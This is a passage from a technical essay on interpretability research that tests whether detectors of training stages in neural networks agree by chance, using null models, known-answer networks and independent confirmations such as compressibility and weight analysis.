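The number of boundaries also depends on the tolerance. When Hoogland and colleagues relaxed it for the regression network, they found possible extra boundaries at steps 7,500, 23,000, 80,000 and 220,000, which raised the total from four to eight.

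These false alarms are more likely to coincide when the analyst uses the same method on both curves. If the loss and the LLC both bend smoothly in log time, and the analyst fits line segments to each, both breakpoints may fall near the middle of the axis. Agreement is then close to certain and is not evidence of stages. Using different rules for the two curves removes this cause of agreement, though a flattening loss can still produce a plateau in the LLC.

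Smoothing can make detectors agree on a boundary at a step where nothing happened. Suppose a network changes at steps 6,500 and 8,500, and the analyst smooths the curves used by two detectors so heavily that the two changes merge. Each detector may then report one boundary at about step 7,400, because the same smoothing moved both signals in the same way. Changing the smoothing width for one detector at a time would help to expose this.

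### The chance of a match in the published runs

Hoogland and colleagues' tables give the timing of the LLC boundaries and the essential dynamics forms but not of loss changepoints, so a chance calculation can only compare the LLC with essential dynamics.

| Network | LLC boundaries | Forms |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | 900; 6,500; 8,500; 17,000 | 7,000; 17,700 |
| Regression network | 1,000; 40,000; 126,000; 320,000 | 2,500; 34,500; 106,100; 168,900 |

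In a simple null model, the LLC boundaries stay where they are and each form falls at a random point in log time between step 100 and the end of the run. Two steps match within a tolerance of 8 per cent if the later one is at most 1.08 times the earlier.

Both of the language model's forms are within 8 per cent of an LLC boundary. The log axis from 100 to 50,000 has length ln 500, or 6.21, and the window around each boundary has length 2 · ln 1.08, or 0.154. The four windows cover 9.9 per cent of the axis, so two forms placed on it at random would both fall inside them with probability 0.099², or about 1 per cent.

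For the regression network, two of the four forms are within 19 per cent of a boundary. The four windows around the boundaries cover 16 per cent of the axis, which is longer here. If four forms were placed at random, at least two would fall inside the windows about 13 per cent of the time, so this agreement could easily be accidental.

Both tolerances were just wide enough to include the matches, and they could only be chosen after seeing the data. Other tolerances give other results for the regression network:

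| Tolerance | Forms that match | Share of the axis covered | Chance of at least as many matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16% | 1 of 4 | 14% | 45% |
| 19% | 2 of 4 | 16% | 13% |
| 35% | 3 of 4 | 28% | 7% |
| 150% | 4 of 4 | 62% | 15% |

The last row uses the tolerance needed to match the form at step 2,500 to the boundary at step 1,000. Windows that wide cover most of the run, so a match means very little. Someone who tried every tolerance and kept the most impressive result would do as well as the 35 per cent row in about 18 per cent of random placements. Correcting for this choice of tolerance raises the language model's figure from about 1 per cent to about 2 per cent.

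The null model also requires a choice of time axis. If random forms are spread evenly over steps instead of log time, the language model's figure at the 8 per cent tolerance is still about 1 per cent. But the regression network's figure at the 19 per cent tolerance rises from 13 to 42 per cent, because its later boundaries have windows tens of thousands of steps wide. Even spacing in steps is a reasonable alternative, since a random walk's waves turn at fixed fractions of the run.

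Extra boundaries make accidental matches more likely. The looser tolerance adds four LLC boundaries, and the windows for the regression network then cover 33 per cent of the log axis. The number of forms that match within 19 per cent does not increase, but the chance of at least two matching by accident rises to about 40 per cent.

Hoogland and colleagues say that essential dynamics corroborates some of these smaller stages, partly because each form's range of influence (the period when the path circles near the form) falls within one of them. But the smaller stages cover the whole run, so a range can fail this test only by crossing a boundary. If four ranges of the published lengths were placed at random in log time, all four would avoid the eight boundaries about a quarter of the time.

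The language model's result is therefore much harder to attribute to chance, but it depends on only two forms. The one at step 17,700 is near the point where component 3 of a random walk would turn. If that form is a random-walk artefact, its closeness to the LLC boundary at step 17,000 may only reflect the run's length. The form at step 7,000 would then be the only evidence left, and a single form placed at random would fall within 8 per cent of some boundary about 10 per cent of the time.

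The gaps also differ in direction. In the language model, the matching forms come 500 and 700 steps after their boundaries. In the regression network, they come 5,500 and 19,900 steps before. If essential dynamics always responded slightly later than the LLC to the same event, the gaps would have the same sign. The order may vary between networks, but nobody has a theory that predicts it.

### Controls that preserve more of the data

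Placing forms independently ignores the distances between them. A shift test keeps those distances by moving one detector's whole list along the axis, with entries that pass the end wrapping back to the start. The test then counts the shifts that produce as many matches as the real data. For the language model, about 2 per cent of shifts in log time give two matches within 8 per cent. This is twice the earlier figure because the two forms are almost as far apart as the boundaries at 6,500 and 17,000, so when one form matches, the other tends to match too. For the regression network, about 15 per cent of shifts give at least two matches within 19 per cent.

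To test the steps that produced a list of boundaries, which shifting the list does not do, an analyst can build surrogate series. These are artificial curves with the same roughness as the real ones but with their features in random places. One method removes the long-term trend from a curve, splits what remains into waves of different lengths, shifts each wave by a random amount and adds the waves back together. The analyst then restores the trend and runs the complete detector on the result, including the smoothing and the tolerance. Surrogates made separately for the loss and the LLC show how often the two detectors agree by chance. Shifting matching waves in both curves by the same amount preserves the correlation between the curves, so the estimate from these surrogates also includes some of the false alarms caused by shared disturbances.

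For essential dynamics, the natural surrogate is a simulated random walk with the same number of outputs and checkpoints as the real run. Hoogland and colleagues simulated such a walk to compare its components with those of the networks. A stronger test would include walks that slow down, and would have someone mark the forms on real and simulated plots without knowing which is which. This would measure false alarms from human judgement as well as from the mathematics.

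Another control is to train several copies of the network from different random seeds, find the loss boundaries and LLC boundaries in each, and compare the loss boundaries from one run with the LLC boundaries from another. If the detectors track events whose timing varies from run to run, boundaries from the same run should agree more closely than boundaries from different runs. If boundaries from different runs agree just as well, the agreement reflects the general course of training, not anything specific to one run.

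With five seeds, one detector's dates can be paired with the other's in 120 ways, only one of which matches every run with itself. That pairing would give the closest agreement by chance about 0.8 per cent of the time. Hoogland and colleagues trained the regression network with five seeds, so this test is feasible. But they report that the boundaries vary only slightly between runs, which limits what the test can show. Suppose each detector's dates are typically wrong by 10 per cent. If the true dates vary by 5 per cent between runs, the typical gap between two detectors is 14 per cent within a run and 16 per cent across runs, a difference that five seeds could hardly detect. If the true dates vary by 30 per cent, the gaps are 14 and 45 per cent.

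Good agreement across seeds weakens the argument from a single run, because something common to all the runs could explain the agreement, such as the regression network's learning rate, which rose until step 250,000 and then fell. The stages could still be real, since a real stage may end at the same step in every run.

The language experiments allow an informal version of this comparison because Hoogland and colleagues also trained a one-layer model. Its predictions came closest to word-pair frequencies at step 900, the same step as in the two-layer model. The one-layer model also has an LLC boundary there, although its LLC fell just before that step while the two-layer model's rose. One model's LLC boundary would therefore match the other's word-pair score at step 900 as well as it matches its own. This is good evidence that models of this kind finish learning word pairs at about that step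 under these training conditions, but it is not evidence that the LLC can detect when one run reaches that point earlier or later than another.

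## Whether the detectors make the same mistakes

A null model shows how often detectors mark boundaries in a run without stages, but not which real boundaries they miss. To find out whether the loss, the LLC and essential dynamics make the same mistakes, a researcher needs training runs whose true boundaries can be determined without the detectors. A few small systems nearly meet this requirement.

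### Deep linear networks

A deep linear network multiplies its input by several weight matrices in sequence, with no nonlinear step between them. It can compute only what a single matrix can, but its loss is not quadratic in the weights. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, solved the training equations for such networks and found long plateaus followed by rapid drops in the loss. According to *Neural networks* (2023), a review of the theory, the network learns the data one mode at a time, where a mode pairs a pattern in the inputs with a pattern in the outputs.

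The timing is simple for a network with one hidden layer, uncorrelated inputs of equal variance, and small balanced starting weights. If s is the strength of a mode in the data and u is its strength in the network, then

du/dt = 2u(s − u)/τ,

where τ is one divided by the learning rate. The time that u takes to grow from a starting value u₀ is therefore

t = (τ/2s) · ln[ u(s − u₀) / (u₀(s − u)) ].

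The network learns strong modes first. Suppose it has 10 inputs, 10 hidden units and 10 outputs, and the data contain three modes with strengths 9, 3 and 1. The learning rate is 0.001, and every mode starts at 0.001.

| Strength of mode | Steps over which it grows from 5% to 95% | Share of the initial loss | Learning coefficient afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 342 to 669 | 89% | 40 |
| 3 | 844 to 1,825 | 10% | 42 |
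| 1 | 1,981 to 4,926 | 1% | 44 |

The last column uses a theorem by Miki Aoyagi, applied as if the data contained only the modes learned so far. Before any learning, the LLC is 37.5. The true LLC therefore rises as much in the third stage as in the second, while the loss falls by only a ninth as much. A loss detector could easily miss the end of the third stage, but an accurate LLC detector should catch it.

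Researchers have only partly tested the accuracy of the LLC estimator. In *The Local Learning Coefficient*, Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023) compared its estimates with Aoyagi's theoretical values in 545 deep linear networks with about a thousand to 100 million weights. The estimates were close to theory at every size, at weights that solved the problem exactly and at weights found by ordinary training. Lau, Furman and colleagues ran 10,000 to 50,000 sampling steps per estimate and kept only the last tenth, whereas Hoogland and colleagues ran 200 steps for their language model.

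All of these networks had finished training. After learning one mode and before learning the next, a network in training sits near a saddle, a point where the loss is flat but still falls in some directions. Sampling chains that start there may learn the next mode. In the example above, learning the third mode lowers the loss by 0.5. If the chains learned it during sampling, they would lower the estimate by about 11 at the language model's nβ of 21.7, although the true coefficient changes by only 2.

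Lau and colleagues also find that too small a step size or too few steps gives an underestimate, while too large a step size gives an overestimate or makes the chain diverge. The best step size depends on the local geometry, so if a researcher uses one setting for a whole run, the error can change wherever the geometry changes, including at real stage boundaries.

*Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (Lakkapragada, 2025) reports smaller errors in another linear case. For a map from 100 inputs to 100 outputs through r hidden units, the theoretical LLC is 100r − 0.5r². The fitted curve was 87.3r − 0.43r², so both coefficients were about 13 or 14 per cent too small. Estimates for polynomial regression also fell below theory. Lakkapragada attributes this to restricting the inputs to a short interval, which he thinks lets different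 polynomials compute the same function. But two different polynomials can't agree on a whole interval. A likelier explanation is that high powers of a number below 1 are almost zero, so their coefficients barely affect the loss and the estimator misses them. At the highest degrees, the polynomials also had more coefficients than the 500 data points could determine.

### The toy model of superposition

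The toy model of superposition is a small nonlinear network that compresses several features into fewer numbers and then reconstructs them. With six features and two numbers, each feature becomes an arrow in a plane, and the arrows form regular polygons during training. In *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023), Chen, Lau and colleagues proved that several of these polygons are critical points of the loss, calculated the LLC for some of them, and then estimated the LLC at the same points.

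| Configuration | Loss | LLC in theory | LLC estimate (standard deviation across chains) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon | 0.0687 | 7 | 7.7 (0.9) |
| Pentagon with one positive bias | 0.0618 | 8.5 | 9.9 (1.3) |
| Hexagon | 0.0482 | 8.5 | 9.0 (0.6) |

During training, the loss fell in steps while the LLC estimate rose in steps, a pattern Chen and colleagues call "opposing staircases". Researchers can check these steps directly, because the weights, drawn as arrows, show which polygon the network has reached. This is good evidence that the loss and the LLC can both mark a real boundary.

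The theory covers only some of the transitions, though. Chen and colleagues don't know the true LLC of the four-sided configurations when there are six features, and most of the transitions they saw in training started from one of these. Of the transitions they list, only the one from the pentagon to the pentagon with a positive bias has a known LLC at both ends. They saw the transition from pentagon to hexagon when sampling from the Bayesian posterior, at 600 to 700 examples, but not in training.

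Their estimates also show how errors in the estimated LLC can depend on the loss. Some four-sided configurations needed a sampling step size 100 times smaller than the pentagon did, and Chen and colleagues discarded any chain in which more than 5 per cent of the draws had a lower loss than the starting point. They couldn't tune the sampler like this for each checkpoint in a training run, because they didn't know in advance which configuration the checkpoint would be near. With one setting throughout, some high-loss configurations received negative estimates, although the ordering stayed correct. The chains escaped more easily from high-loss points, so the error shrank as the loss fell. A sudden drop in the loss could therefore make the LLC estimate jump even if the true LLC stayed the same.

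The loss detector's results in this model depend on the rule used to mark transitions. Lakkapragada trained 60 copies and marked a transition wherever the smoothed loss fell by at least 10 per cent of its total decrease. He then fitted a line relating the time between transitions to the change in free energy. The line sloped upwards, but it sloped downwards with a cruder rule that did not smooth the loss. Any measurement of shared errors would therefore apply only to the particular loss rule used.

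A third known-answer case comes from modular addition, where a network may memorise its training examples long before it generalises, a delay called grokking. In *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) derived formulas for the LLC of small networks that square their hidden activity, and found that estimated LLC curves tracked the onset of generalisation. The training loss is near zero both before and after this onset, so a detector that uses only the training loss should miss it. Runs that never generalise could serve as controls. In Lakkapragada's experiments on the same task, 332 of 500 networks did not grok.

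None of these studies counts how often the loss and the LLC miss the same boundary or report the same false one, and none includes essential dynamics. They do show that the materials for such a count exist.

### A decline that most signals missed

The closest published test, Kakati's *Improving Signals, Declining Encoder* (2026), concerns a different set of signals. Kakati trained image encoders by self-supervised learning, which uses no labels, and tested whether the signals engineers usually monitor would show that an encoder had lost something it had learned. Those signals are the loss and statistics of the features, which are the numbers the encoder produces for each image.

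The images came from a simulator of particle showers, so he knew the three factors behind each one, two that set the shower's shape and one that set its energy. At every checkpoint he froze the encoder and used a linear method to predict the factors from its features. He measured accuracy on new images as R², which is 1 for perfect prediction, and called the average "readability". In nine of ten runs with the default settings, readability rose, then fell abruptly and never returned to its peak. Nonlinear methods showed the same fall. Across the 28 declining runs he used to compare checkpoints, median readability was 0.97 at its peak and 0.77 at the end.

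Meanwhile the loss kept falling and most of the other signals kept improving. Kakati compared eleven signals between runs that declined and runs that did not. Eight of them had better values in the declining runs at every checkpoint after the decline began.

He then applied three standard changepoint methods to each signal. These methods add up or average recent deviations and raise an alarm when the result passes a threshold. He set the thresholds on separate control runs that did not decline, and counted an alarm as timely if it came within ten epochs (passes through 64,000 images) of the onset. He could score 26 of the 28 declines in this test. The table gives the best result for each signal across all the methods and variants he tried.

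| Signal | What it measures | Timely alarms in 26 declines |
|---|---|---|
| TwoNN | Number of dimensions the features occupy | 9 |
| α-ReQ | How quickly the variance of the features falls off across directions | 9 |
| SIGReg | Distance of the network's outputs from a normal distribution | 9 |
| RankMe | How evenly the features spread over directions | 6 |
| κ | Ratio of the largest to the smallest spread | 5 |
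| Training loss | The training objective | 4 |
| Feature standard deviation | Overall spread of the features | 4 |
| NE-Sum | Total variance relative to the largest direction | 4 |
| LiDAR | How evenly differences between groups of images spread over directions | 3 |
| DSE | Entropy of the similarities between images | 2 |
| Self-Cluster | How far the features bunch together | 2 |

The best signals found about a third of the declines. Among the 13 runs that did not decline, TwoNN gave false alarms in six or seven, α-ReQ in five and SIGReg in two. Kakati picked each best result after seeing the data, so a new set of runs would probably give lower counts. One of his two procedures also set thresholds using epochs 30 to 60, when seven of the 26 declines began.

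The loss, RankMe and LiDAR raised timely alarms for 4, 6 and 3 of the 26 declines, so together they caught at most 13, and all three missed at least 13. If their misses were independent, all three would have missed about 15, and if the misses overlapped as much as possible, 20. The totals aren't enough to work out how much the misses overlapped, but a table of alarms for each run could show it. Someone could probably build one from the code and checkpoints Kakati has released.

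The checkpoint comparison does give a joint error rate. Kakati asked which checkpoint each signal would have selected as the best. In all 28 declining runs, the loss and RankMe selected one at or after the onset of the decline, and LiDAR did so in 27. All three therefore made the same mistake in 27 of 28 runs, and an engineer who treated their agreement as confirmation would have been wrong. Each signal's choice fell short of the best available checkpoint by a median of 0.21 in readability, the same shortfall as taking the last checkpoint.

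A correlation coefficient would not reveal this failure, because the loss and RankMe were wrong in every run, so their errors did not vary. All three signals tended to improve with training, so they favoured late checkpoints whether or not the encoder had declined. This resembles Claveau's model of a fixed bias, in which a second report adds nothing to the first. Any measurement of shared mistakes should therefore include the joint error rate as well as the correlation.

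LiDAR's errors also depended heavily on its inputs. LiDAR compares groups of images, and Kakati at first built the groups wrongly, so that images in a group shared their energy but differed in shape. With these groups, and with thresholds based on the control runs, two of the changepoint methods found 23 to 25 of the 26 declines, with at most one false alarm in 13 runs. With the correct groups, the same formula and methods found at most one decline. But building the wrong groups required knowing which factors were shape and which were energy, and that information isn't available in a real training run. The score from the wrong groups also rose during the decline, so it detected the change well but made it look like an improvement.

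### How far this applies to stages

The loss is the only measure used in both Kakati's test and the triangulation argument. Kakati did not estimate the LLC or plot the path of the outputs. The declines he found also differ from most stage boundaries, because the encoder lost an ability rather than gaining one. The training objective never required the encoder to keep the lost information, since both views of each image shared the same factors. A language model that lost a useful ability would usually predict some tokens worse, so its loss would be more likely to show the change.

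The alarm rules also differ. Kakati's methods looked for departures from the usual course of training, while the stage procedures examine the whole run afterwards. Kakati says the failure of his three methods doesn't show that the decline was undetectable from these signals.

Kakati's results apply best here as a warning that different detectors can miss the same change. An encoder reorganised abruptly in a known way, and signals with different formulas mostly failed to show when it happened. If the loss, the LLC and essential dynamics all show nothing at some step, that is weak evidence that nothing happened there. The results are less informative about whether detectors agree on a false boundary, which matters more for the triangulation argument. Kakati counts false alarms separately for each signal and does not report how many signals raised one in the same run.

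### Programs that fail together

Software engineers faced the same problem in the 1980s. For critical systems, some proposed having several teams write the same program separately and using the majority answer. Others proposed testing two versions against each other and treating the output as correct whenever they agreed. Both proposals rely on the assumption that separately written programs seldom fail on the same input. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

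Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 random tests to be accepted. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared their outputs with those of a "gold" program, which had already gone through several million tests in an earlier experiment. Six versions never failed, and the worst was correct on more than 99 per cent of the inputs.

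At these failure rates, two or more programs would have failed on about 127 of the million inputs if their failures had been independent. Two or more actually failed on 1,255 inputs, and on two of those, eight programs failed. Knight and Leveson calculated that the excess was about 100 standard deviations and rejected independence.

The correlation between failures varied widely from pair to pair. One version from Virginia failed on 323 inputs, and a version from California failed on all of them, although fewer than one joint failure would be expected if the two failed independently. The correlation between their failures was about 0.59. Another pair, also from different universities, failed together on 52 inputs when about 22 would be expected, a correlation of less than 0.01.

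Programs that shared a coding mistake often failed on different inputs. Four programmers wrongly assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was the same as comparing the angles, which fails when the computer rounds the numbers. This fault caused 71 to 206 failures in each version, but made more than one version fail on the same input only eight times. Likewise, listing the inputs that two stage detectors share can't replace counting how often they fail together. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone, and that testing may catch unusual mistakes more easily than common ones.

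### A joint-error study for stage detectors

A similar study of stage detectors would replace the gold program with a network whose stage boundaries can be calculated from its weights. In a deep linear network, multiplying the weight matrices together gives the strength of each mode at every checkpoint, without using the loss or sampling chains. Varying the strengths between runs would move the boundaries by known amounts. Making two strengths almost equal would merge two stages into one, which would test whether the detectors report a boundary that isn't there.

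The study also needs runs without stages, and a linear network with a single weight matrix, trained on the same data, is a good choice. With uncorrelated inputs of equal variance, every error shrinks by the same proportion at each step, so the loss falls smoothly and the outputs move in a straight line, apart from training noise. The network's loss is quadratic in all 100 weights, so its true LLC is 50. But because of the slope term derived earlier, the loss and LLC detectors might both falsely report a boundary where the loss levelled off. Testing this prediction would take little compute. Noise would also bend the path of the outputs, so the runs would show how often random-walk artefacts produce a form at the same step.

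Some of these runs should include a learning-rate cut or an optimiser restart. Lau and colleagues found that image classifiers trained with higher learning rates ended up with lower LLC estimates, so a cut may well change the LLC as well as the loss. If "boundary" means a reorganisation of the model, any boundary reported at a cut in the single-matrix network is false.

Before looking at these runs, the researcher should fix the smoothing, the tolerances and the width of a match, using separate runs to choose them. Each run is then divided into windows of equal length in log time, and each detector either fires or stays silent in each window. The counts for the loss and the LLC might look like this, with numbers invented to match the earlier example of detectors that fire at 80 per cent of real boundaries and 20 per cent of other steps:

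| | Both fire | Only the loss | Only the LLC | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 windows with a planted boundary | 275 | 45 | 45 | 35 |
| 1,000 windows without one | 88 | 112 | 112 | 688 |

Independent detectors would both fire in about 40 of the 1,000 windows without a boundary, not 88. The correlation between their false alarms is

(0.088 − 0.2²) / (0.2 · 0.8) = 0.3.

When both detectors fire, the odds of a boundary rise by a factor of 0.6875/0.088, or 7.8, compared with 16 if their errors were independent. When both are silent, the odds fall by a factor of 7.9 instead of 16. Even if both detectors found every real boundary, both firing would raise the odds by a factor of only 1/0.088, or about 11.

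With essential dynamics included as the third detector, the study should directly count the windows in which all three fire falsely, because the pairwise figures don't determine that number. If each detector has a false-alarm rate of 20 per cent and each pair fires falsely together in 8.8 per cent of windows, all three could fire falsely together in anywhere from none to 8.8 per cent of windows. The researcher should also record how early or late each detector places the boundaries it finds. The correlation between these timing errors is the r in the formula for the effective number of detectors.

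The number of runs needed depends on how strong a claim the researcher wants to support. If no joint false alarm appears in 300 independent windows without a boundary, the researcher can be about 95 per cent confident that the joint false-alarm rate is below the 1 per cent needed for a factor of 100. A factor of 1,000 would take about 3,000 windows. Windows from the same run are not fully independent, so the real numbers would be larger, but small networks train quickly. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't establish independent failure at the extreme reliability that life-critical software needs, but stage detection needs much less reliability.

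The harder problem is applying the measured rates to a large transformer. Lau and colleagues reduced the sampling step size 25-fold between their smallest and largest networks, and an estimator tuned for a small linear network may not make the same errors in a language model. Repeating the study across network sizes, sampling settings and the nonlinear known-answer cases would show whether the joint false-alarm rate stays stable. If it ranged from 2 to 20 per cent, agreement could multiply the odds that a stage is real by at most 50 at the lowest rate and at most 5 at the highest, and an analyst with a new network would not know which limit applied.

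## What independent confirmation would look like

Nobody has measured how often the detectors raise false alarms together in a large transformer, but an analyst can look for evidence that doesn't share the detectors' weaknesses. Each kind of evidence in the table removes a different dependence. The kinds lower down take more work, but they remove dependences that would remain after adding another detector on the same run.

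| Kind of confirmation | What it removes | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Another summary of the same outputs | Reliance on one formula, such as the average loss | The same outputs, checkpoints and run |
| A measure of the weights or attention patterns | Reliance on the outputs and the loss function | Anything that disturbs the weights |
| Different evaluation data | Quirks of one sample of text | The loss function, the sampling method and the checkpoints |
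| Another seed or architecture | Accidents of one run | A shared schedule, data order and analysis |
| An intervention on the mechanism | Causes that act equally on changed and unchanged runs | Side effects of the intervention |
| A prediction made before the event | Choices made after seeing the result | Signals that come early in every run, whatever happens later |

### Compression and volume

Compressibility is the LLC's closest relative. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, tested it on checkpoints from throughout the training of the Pythia language models. They rounded the weights so that each could take only a limited number of evenly spaced values, and found the smallest number that kept the rise in loss within 0.5. According to the theory, a network with a high LLC has a small low-loss region and therefore needs a fine grid:

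bits per weight ≈ (LLC / d) · log₂(1/ε),

where d is the number of weights and ε is the tolerated rise in loss. On the checkpoints they used for the fit, the required number of values rose in a straight line with the LLC, with R² of at least 0.98. They call this an "independent check" on LLC estimates in large transformers.

The rounding check has much in common with the LLC estimate it is meant to confirm. Because its tolerance is in units of loss, both methods move the weights away from a checkpoint and measure how much the same loss rises. They differ only in how they move the weights, but that does help with the slope term derived earlier. The LLC's chains drift downhill, while rounding pushes a weight up about as often as down, so the effect of a slope mostly cancels. A plateau in both measures would therefore be harder to attribute to a flattening loss.

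The tolerance is also coarse, since a loss increase of 0.5 multiplies the typical probability of the correct token by 0.61. In Hoogland and colleagues' language model, the loss fell by only 0.18 between steps 6,500 and 8,500, so a whole stage could fit inside the tolerance. Urdshals and colleagues did find similar curves at other tolerances. The formula predicts at most half a bit per weight at a tolerance of 0.5, because the LLC cannot exceed d/2, but even a weight limited to two values takes one bit. The formula leaves out constants and holds only for small tolerances, so the experiment tests whether the two quantities rise together, not whether the theory predicts their size.

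Two quantities that both rise during training will correlate strongly even if they have little to do with each other. For example, the numbers from 1 to 10 and their squares have an R² of 0.95. Urdshals and colleagues note that their compressibility curves look much the same plotted against the training step as against the LLC. A stricter test would compare the changes in both quantities between consecutive checkpoints. A test for stages would check whether both measures level off at the same steps, but most of the Pythia LLC curves rise smoothly and have no stage boundaries to confirm.

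*Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) estimates the size of the region of weights in which a network behaves almost identically, without using the loss. It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one network's output probabilities are from another's and is zero when they match. Starting from a checkpoint, Scherlis and Belrose moved the weights in a random direction until the average divergence on held-out inputs reached 0.01. They repeated this in many directions to estimate the region's size, which they express as the probability that randomly initialised weights would land in it. For a Pythia model with 31 million weights, that probability is about one in 10 to the power of 360 million.

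At every point in training, the divergence has its minimum at the checkpoint by definition, so the slope term that contaminates the LLC is exactly zero. The method also needs only inputs, not correct answers. It still uses the same checkpoints and, like essential dynamics, the model's outputs.

The volume is hard to estimate, though. Suppose the region is an ellipsoid in 1,000 dimensions, with a radius of 1 along half its axes and 10 along the other half. A random direction reaches the edge at a distance of about 1.4, but a sphere with the same volume would have a radius of 3.2. A typical sample therefore underestimates the volume by a factor of about 10^350. Scherlis and Belrose reduce the error by sampling flat directions more often, using the running averages of squared gradients that the Adam optimiser keeps. Those are gradients of the training loss, so the corrected estimate depends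 on the loss again. In Pythia, the estimates with and without this correction moved in parallel during training, which suggests that the loss has little effect on the shape of the curve. Scherlis and Belrose say it is unclear how close either estimate is to the true volume.

The volume and the LLC also respond to different changes. In Pythia the volume grew with the divergence cutoff roughly as in a quadratic bowl, with an exponent of half the number of weights. The LLC is useful because its exponent can be lower. If the volume's exponent stays near its maximum throughout training, changes in volume mostly reflect the steepness of the bowl, which the LLC ignores. A boundary that appeared in both measures would therefore be good evidence of a broad change in the network, but its absence from one of them would be only weak evidence against it.

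No published comparison tests this on stages, but the 31-million-weight Pythia model appears in both studies. Its volume fell quickly at first and then smoothly, but Urdshals and colleagues list the Pythia models with 14 to 70 million weights as exceptions to the smooth rise of the LLC. The volume therefore doesn't support treating the LLC's irregularities in this model as stages. They may come from instability in the original training, which Urdshals and colleagues suspected at some checkpoints.

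The volume did reflect a known event in an image classifier's training. Scherlis and Belrose trained one copy normally and another with an added objective that rewarded bad performance on a set of "poison" images. The second copy had the larger volume for much of training, but its volume dropped below the normal copy's at about step 30,000, when its losses on the validation and poison images began to diverge strongly.

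### Reading the weights directly

In a small enough network, stages can be checked without using outputs or loss. Urdshals and Urdshals (2025), in *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers*, trained a one-layer transformer with two attention heads to sort lists of ten numbers between 0 and 50. They multiplied a head's weight matrices together to get a table of how strongly the head copies each number, which shows what the head is doing at any checkpoint.

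In the first hundred steps or so, the loss fell steeply and the LLC rose. Both then stayed roughly flat while the two heads copied overlapping ranges of numbers. Later, the LLC fell as the heads divided the numbers between them, so a turning point in the LLC coincided with a specific reorganisation of the weights.

Urdshals and Urdshals chose the boundaries partly by eye, using some combination of changes in the loss, the LLC and the weight tables, so the weights were not a blind check on the LLC. They also note that a rule based only on the peaks and troughs of the measures would miss the stage of overlapping heads.

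A control experiment weakens the evidence linking the division of labour between heads to the fall in the LLC. A model with one head cannot divide labour this way, but its LLC also fell slightly. Part of the fall with two heads may have the same unknown cause. To attribute the rest to specialisation, a researcher would have to show that the LLC reliably falls further with two heads than with one.

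Measures of the weights can also mislead. Urdshals and Urdshals tracked the combined rank of the heads' tables, a count of the independent patterns they contain. In a version of the model without normalisation layers, the rank dropped while accuracy was still only 20 per cent. They attribute the drop to weight decay, which shrinks the weights during training. The LLC fell only later, when the heads divided the numbers among themselves. An analyst who treated the rank as ground truth would have put the boundary too early.

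### Changing the evaluation data

Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, studied the same two-layer language model as the original stage experiments. They estimated an LLC for each attention head by letting the sampling chains move only that head's weights, then used a clustering algorithm to group the heads by their LLC curves over training. The groups matched the heads' functions, which they had worked out from attention patterns and from ablation (switching a head off and seeing what the model gets wrong).

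The match is good evidence that the LLC curves reflect what the heads do, but weaker evidence about stage boundaries. The algorithm compares whole curves, so it can group heads because their LLCs are similarly high rather than because they change at the same step. The stages shown in the background of the plots also come from the earlier paper, so they are not a new division of the run.

Changing the data gives a sharper test. Wang and colleagues predicted that the LLC would fall on code for heads that memorise common phrases and rise for induction heads, because code repeats names and syntax. Both predictions held. The two induction heads had nearly equal LLCs on general text at the end of training, but one had a much higher LLC on code. They inferred that this head had specialised in patterns common in code. They also switched off each head and looked at the tokens where the loss rose most.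 For the head with the higher LLC on code, these more often involved punctuation and special characters.

The ablation test does not use the sampling chains, so it could have exposed an error in the sampling. However, it still uses the loss to choose the examples, and both tests use the same network. Changing the evaluation data cannot rule out a learning-rate cut as the cause of a boundary, because the cut may affect the LLC on every dataset. Changing the data is more useful for identifying what changed at a boundary. If the LLC levels off at step 8,500 on code but not on news articles, the change probably concerns skills that matter for code.

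Wang and colleagues also report from the head-by-head curves that in-context learning developed at different times in the two induction heads. A single boundary for the whole model may therefore average two events, and the loss, the LLC and essential dynamics may weight those events differently.

### More seeds and other architectures

A signal can recur perfectly across seeds without marking a stage. Yang (2026), in *Feature Lottery*, derives a signal from a network's internal activations. A probe tries to describe the activations as several round clusters of equal width. If the clusters are too wide for the spread of the data, the best description puts all the cluster centres at the same point. The centres separate once the precision (one divided by the squared width) exceeds

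critical precision = 1 / largest variance of the activations.

For example, if the largest variance is 4, the centres separate when the precision rises above 0.25. Yang's signal is the ratio of the probe's precision to this threshold, and computing it doesn't require labels or the network's loss.

Yang trained small transformers on modular addition in five settings with three seeds each. In all 15 runs, the ratio passed 1 between steps 34 and 60. The networks grokked much later, after about 1,250 steps on average in the fastest setting and 38,150 in the slowest one that grokked. Three runs without weight decay had not grokked when they ended at step 50,000. The crossing is very reproducible, but it happened whether or not a run grokked, so seeing it doesn't change the odds of grokking.

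The three failures aren't conclusive either. With weak weight decay, Yang's networks took 147,167 steps on average to grok, so a run that stops at 50,000 steps can't show that a network without weight decay would never grok.

Yang says the clustered state becomes possible at the crossing, and that the delay occurs because the network is slow to leave its old state. That may be right, but agreement across seeds cannot confirm it. To confirm it, a researcher would have to show that some later measurement differs between runs that will grok and runs that won't.

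Varying the architecture rules out more alternative explanations than varying the seed. In the list-sorting experiments, two heads still divided the numbers between them when the model had three or four heads, when it trained without weight decay, and when it had no normalisation layers. The LLC fell each time this happened, so weight decay can't be the whole explanation. The Pythia models all trained on the same data in the same order, so a boundary that appeared at the same step in every model could come from the data stream, and adding more model sizes wouldn't reveal this. Ruling that out would require shuffling the data between runs.

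### Interfering with training

None of the evidence so far distinguishes a boundary caused by a new mechanism from one caused by something else that happened at the same time. An experimenter can tell them apart by preventing the mechanism from forming and checking whether the boundary still appears. Existing perturbation experiments partly do this.

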